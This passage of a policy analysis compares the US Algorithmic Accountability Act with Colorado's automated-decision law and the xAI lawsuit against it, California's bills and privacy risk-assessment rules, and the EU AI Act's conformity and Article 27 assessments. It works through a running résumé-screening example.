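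The 2026 law also dropped the phrase "material legal or similarly significant effect", which removed most of the verbal resemblance to Clarke's bill. It now covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce an output that helps someone make a decision. Clarke's bill also contains the words "uses computation", but California's privacy rules are a more likely source because they contain the same words and also refer to personal information.

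### The lawsuit and the unfinished rules

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the 2024 law was due to take effect. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Under this theory, a company that adjusts its software to bring an impact ratio of 0.70 closer to 1.00 is itself treating people differently by sex. The same argument could be used against the mitigation duty in Clarke's bill. However, a challenge to a federal law would need a different constitutional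 basis, because the Fourteenth Amendment, on which the department relied, restricts only the states.

No court has ruled on these claims. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that all sides had accepted. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not pursue violations of the 2024 law, or of any law that replaced it in that session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The company has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request one. It may have little left to challenge, since the 2026 law removed many of the disputed provisions, as EPIC pointed out. But only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so it could take effect on January 1, 2027, with nobody able to enforce it.

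The attorney general must also adopt rules by that date. His office published a first draft in August. The draft clarifies when human review counts as meaningful and what a company must tell someone after an adverse decision (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). A revised draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) dismisses the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" because the promise would not bind him later. EPIC called the draft a positive step but warned that it still let companies avoid responsibility. By early December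 there was no report of final rules.

### California's bills and privacy rules

Two unsuccessful California bills came closer to Clarke's approach than Colorado's law did. AB 13, the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021, encouraged companies bidding for state contracts to submit an impact assessment covering how their system worked, how they had tested it and whether it might disadvantage protected groups. The bill stalled in the state Senate in August 2021. It resembled Clarke's bill in name and method, but relied on the state's purchasing power instead of regulating private companies' decisions generally.

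AB 2930, from 2024, has the clearest textual link to Clarke's bill. It covered decisions with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life, the same phrase Clarke's bill uses. Its examples of essential utilities, as Rice and colleagues list them, were electricity, heat, water, internet, telecommunications access and transportation. Clarke's bill gives the same examples in the same order, and both bills include adoption and reproductive services. The GDPR has no such list. AB 2930's drafters almost certainly used the federal text or something copied from it, but they added criminal justice and voting to the areas covered.

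California now requires a risk assessment under its privacy law. A company that uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as whom to hire, must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, including unlawful discrimination, and record its safeguards. It must do this before a new use begins, or by the end of 2027 for older uses, and review the assessment at least every three years. The first filings with the state's privacy agency, due in April 2028, will contain summary information and a signed certification, and the agency can demand the full assessments.

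California's system comes from a ballot measure that the state's voters approved in November 2020, which told the agency to require regular risk assessments from businesses. The system closely resembles the bill's full assessments and summary reports, but Clarke and her cosponsors did not add yearly summary reports to their bill until February 2022, so California cannot have taken the idea of filing from them.

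The California rules cover fewer systems than the bill. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making to be covered. If a trained employee understands the software's score, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to decide, the system falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The rules would cover the résumé screener if it rejected applicants by itself, but perhaps not if a recruiter properly reviewed each score. Clarke's bill would cover it either way.

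### Are mandatory assessments worth their cost?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact assessments are perhaps the worst way to regulate AI. He compares them to the environmental reviews that he thinks made it harder to build things in America. He argues that both treat a project as guilty until its owner proves otherwise. He also objects to treating every difference between groups as evidence of discrimination, since almost any way of making decisions produces some difference.

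Ball's most precise criticism is that an assessment of the software alone cannot show whether it is better or worse than the people it replaced. This applies to New York's audit, which would report the 0.70 without the 0.60, and to Colorado's 2024 assessment. It applies much less to Clarke's bill, which requires companies to evaluate the old process first, although only for harms they already know about.

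Ball's argument about general-purpose AI is harder to answer. Legislators designed these assessments for software with one task, such as scoring loan applications, but a business may use a single language model for dozens of tasks. He notes that under Connecticut's SB 2, plumbers and electricians might have counted as providers of essential services and might have needed an assessment for any use of AI that affected who could hire them. He adds that most businesses are poorly equipped to test a language model for bias in so many settings. Clarke's bill limits the problem by exempting smaller companies and listing the decisions it covers. A large company that used one model for hiring, lending and customer service would still have to assess the first two uses.

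EPIC takes the opposite view, though it was not replying to Ball. It describes the assessments and other duties that Colorado removed as "important safety and testing requirements" and regards the remaining rights as limited. The hiring example supports its position. A rejected woman in Colorado may learn that software scored her résumé, and may get a person to review it. She cannot tell from her own case that the software passes women at 0.70 times the rate of men, because calculating that ratio requires records of many applicants. If the employer does not have to examine those records, the pattern may go unnoticed until someone sues.

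Neither side has much evidence about how well the assessments work or what they cost. Colorado repealed its requirement before anyone could measure either, and Crenshaw complains that the state has not published a cost estimate even for its narrower replacement. New York's experience shows that a disclosure law achieves little when the regulator cannot tell who is covered, but it provides little evidence about the value of a full assessment. California may provide better evidence after the first filings in 2028, if its privacy agency asks to see the assessments behind them.

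## Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, already law, requires companies to check their software for hiring, lending and similar decisions, though its main duties will not apply until December 2027. The bill and the AI Act took shape over the same years. The GDPR, a forerunner of both, took effect in May 2018, and the first version of the bill followed in April 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the bill's sponsors introduced a rewritten version in February 2022. The EU's institutions signed the AI Act on June 13, 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

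These dates would allow influence in either direction, but there is little sign of it. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) compare the two measures in detail in *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, but neither they nor Oduro and colleagues mention either measure citing or borrowing text from the other. The similarities have other likely explanations. The 2019 bill and the AI Act both regulate "high-risk" systems, but the GDPR had already made high risk the trigger for an impact assessment. Mökander and colleagues point out that the 2022 bill's assessments before and after deployment mirror the EU's checks before and after sale. However, the 2019 bill already covered both new and existing systems, and the EU's checks follow its older product-safety laws for goods such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article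 86, uses the GDPR's test of legal or similarly significant effects, without the word "material" that the bill adds.

### How the EU Act works

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, while Clarke's bill contains no comparable bans. The banned uses include most attempts to infer employees' emotions at work and "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act's first major amendment, added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

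The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others fall under Annex III, which lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts, and elections. The list overlaps with the bill's critical decisions but covers many more government uses.

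Developers have most of the duties. They must manage a system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Before it is sold, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the developer does the assessment itself. The developer then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must follow a plan for monitoring the system's performance and report serious incidents. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template for that plan, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

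The EU AI Act bars developers from selling a high-risk system that fails its requirements, whereas Clarke's bill would let a company deploy a system whatever its assessment found, as long as the company tried to mitigate any serious harm. But the EU requirements do not include a minimum impact ratio, so software that selects women at 0.70 times the rate of men could still pass its conformity assessment.

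Some deployers must also conduct a "fundamental rights impact assessment" under Article 27 before they first use a system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how they will handle problems and complaints, then notify a regulator of the results. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

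The European Parliament added Article 27 to the Commission's 2021 proposal after Clarke and her co-sponsors had introduced their 2022 bill, so it is the part of the EU Act most likely to show Clarke's influence. Even so, it most closely resembles the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Deployers may reuse relevant parts of that assessment, and the law firm Freshfields describes the Article 27 assessment as a broader version of it, extending from personal data to rights such as freedom of expression and access to justice.

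### The hiring software in Europe

If the employer with the résumé software operated in the EU, the software vendor would carry out the conformity assessment. The vendor would test the software on its own data and document any potentially discriminatory effects. It might not learn of the 0.70 figure, which comes from this employer's applicants, unless the employer shared its results as part of post-sale monitoring. Neither company would have to record the human screeners' figure of 0.60.

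The employer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software, and tell applicants about it. As an ordinary private company, it would not have to conduct an Article 27 assessment. Recital 96 links private providers of public services to tasks in the public interest, such as education, health care, social services and housing. A private hospital that used the same software to hire nurses would therefore probably have to conduct the assessment, but a clothing retailer would not. The retailer would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because it would be scoring job applicants automatically.

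| Company or agency | Clarke's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the résumé software, with $6 million in revenue | Impact assessment | Conformity assessment, then monitoring |
| Private employer with $80 million in revenue | Impact assessment | No Article 27 assessment, unless it provides public services |
| City government that uses the software to hire staff | Not covered | Article 27 assessment |
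| Bank that scores applicants for consumer loans | Not covered | Article 27 assessment |

For hiring software, the EU AI Act places the main duty on the vendor, which can change the software. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would also place a duty on the employer, which has the applicants' records and can compare the software's results with its own past decisions.

### The delay to December 2027

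The EU's high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendment postponed that date to December 2, 2027. The same delay applies to Article 27. For AI in regulated products, the requirements apply from August 2, 2028. The European Parliament approved the amendment on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

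According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, the delay occurred because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their supervision and conformity-assessment arrangements. Together, these problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU kept its assessments, whereas Colorado repealed its own the same year.

The new dates also widen an exemption. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor releases the résumé software in early 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged, the vendor and a private employer might never have to meet the high-risk requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. Clarke's bill has no similar exemption and would require companies to assess systems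 they already use.

### What scholars thought the EU could learn from the bill

A few months after the sponsors introduced the 2022 bill, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Mökander and colleagues at Oxford and University College London asked what US and EU legislators could learn from each other's measures. They wrongly claimed that neither measure would prohibit any use of automated systems, though the Commission's proposal already contained bans. Their six main points about the bill, three favorable and three critical, are more useful, and US and EU legislators have since had time to act on them.

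Scholars who compared the bill with the EU AI Act most admired its use of the term "automated decision system" instead of "AI system." The term covers any mix of machine learning and hand-written rules, so nobody has to settle what counts as intelligence, and the law does not become outdated when the technology changes. They urged the EU to adopt it, but the EU did not. The final EU definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A simple points formula in a spreadsheet would probably fall outside that definition, and might also fall outside the narrower term in Clarke's 2025 House bill. Only Wyden's Senate version keeps the recommended wording.

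They also praised the bill for defining its scope by the type of decision a system is used to make. They argued that ethical problems often come from the wider process in which people use software, so a law should identify the decisions that need public oversight. Both 2025 versions of the bill keep this approach. The contrast with the EU was weaker than they suggested, because Annex III also lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The final EU Act moved a little closer to the bill by exempting some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. The résumé software would not qualify for this exemption, because it profiles people.

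They also praised the requirement to compare new software with the process it replaces. They wrote that companies and courts need this benchmark because human judgment has its own biases and software can sometimes produce fairer decisions. The 2025 bills keep the requirement, but the Senate version applies it only to a "new" process. An employer that had used its résumé software for years before the FTC's rules took effect might never have to compare it with the human screeners it replaced. The EU Act requires no such comparison, even under Article 27, so Dean Ball's objection to assessing software alone applies fully to the EU's approach.

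### What they thought the bill could learn from the EU

Mökander and colleagues criticized the bill for covering only large companies. It leaves out government agencies, including those that use software to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. They also feared that a large company could avoid the bill's requirements by contracting out its decisions to a small one. They preferred the EU's approach of giving companies of every size the same duties and helping smaller ones comply.

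The sponsors did not take this advice. According to Congress Docket, the 2025 House bill keeps the size thresholds and still covers only companies under the FTC's jurisdiction. Its thresholds are lower for developers, so it covers many smaller vendors, which reduces the risk of evasion. But a large employer that handed its hiring to a very small agency might argue that only the agency had deployed the software. Clarke has since used a separate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, to address the omission of government.

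The EU kept its approach and extended some of the help to medium-sized companies in 2026. The vendor with $6 million in revenue could probably use a simplified form for its technical documentation, but would still have to complete the conformity assessment. This protects applicants better than an exemption does, at some cost to small vendors. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies and can discourage them from entering the market.

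They also criticized the bill for not defining "performance." A lender could report that its software approves the same share of applicants in every group but omit that it offers some groups smaller loans. A company could also stop collecting demographic data to avoid making comparisons. More fundamentally, the sponsors seemed to want both equal treatment and equal outcomes, although common definitions of fairness conflict in all but the simplest cases.

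The 2025 Senate text still leaves performance undefined and still excuses companies that lack demographic data. Oduro and colleagues take a more forgiving view, regarding the missing test as work left for developers, lawyers, policymakers and affected communities. The bill lets the FTC finish that work by writing specific requirements for each type of decision, such as impact ratios in hiring. Unless the agency does so, companies will be able to choose the measure that makes their software look best.

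The EU Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness either. Oduro and colleagues had warned that European limits on collecting demographic information would make discrimination hard to detect, but since July 2026 the Act has let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. According to the Future of Life Institute text, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

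Mökander and colleagues found the bill too vague. They accepted as normal for a US law that it leaves many choices to the FTC, but objected that phrases such as "to the extent possible" weaken its requirements. That phrase remains in the 2025 Senate text, where it qualifies the duty to consult stakeholders, the entire list of assessment steps and the contents of the summary report. Its effect is limited because a company would have to tell the FTC which steps it had found infeasible and why, and the FTC could then challenge a weak excuse.

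The EU's requirements have also been imprecise. The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be free of errors and complete, but the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible." The EU also left much of the technical detail to standards bodies, whose late work contributed to the 2026 delay. Clarke's bill would face a similar risk of delay, since companies would have no duties until the FTC had written its rules.

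### How alike the assessments look to a developer

Oduro and colleagues see "core similarities" for developers between the bill's impact assessments and the EU's conformity assessments. Both require developers to track much the same features of a system during development and after deployment. As evidence, they cite capAI, a conformity-assessment tool from Oxford researchers that shares many basic elements with existing tools for algorithmic impact assessment. The vendor of the résumé software could probably use much of the same documentation of its data, tests and monitoring in both markets. Its customers would benefit less from the overlap, because the bill would require a private employer to assess the software and the EU Act generally does not.

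Oduro and colleagues also find that the two differ in purpose. The EU Act is based on fundamental rights. It bans systems that threaten those rights too severely and sorts the rest into levels of oversight, so developers have to add a human rights analysis to their usual compliance work. Clarke's bill is meant to protect consumers, and its assessments focus on measuring and reducing harm.

The bill does more than the AI Act to involve affected people because it requires consultation with their representatives. Oduro and colleagues valued this because advocates can identify harms that statistical tests miss, though they noted that advocacy organizations' own concerns would influence how they represented communities. They also reported critics' complaints that the EU proposal paid much less attention to affected communities. Article 27 has since narrowed this difference by requiring some deployers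 to identify the groups at risk. But Recital 96 only suggests that deployers consult them, so a city government could complete its assessment of the résumé software without consulting any applicants.
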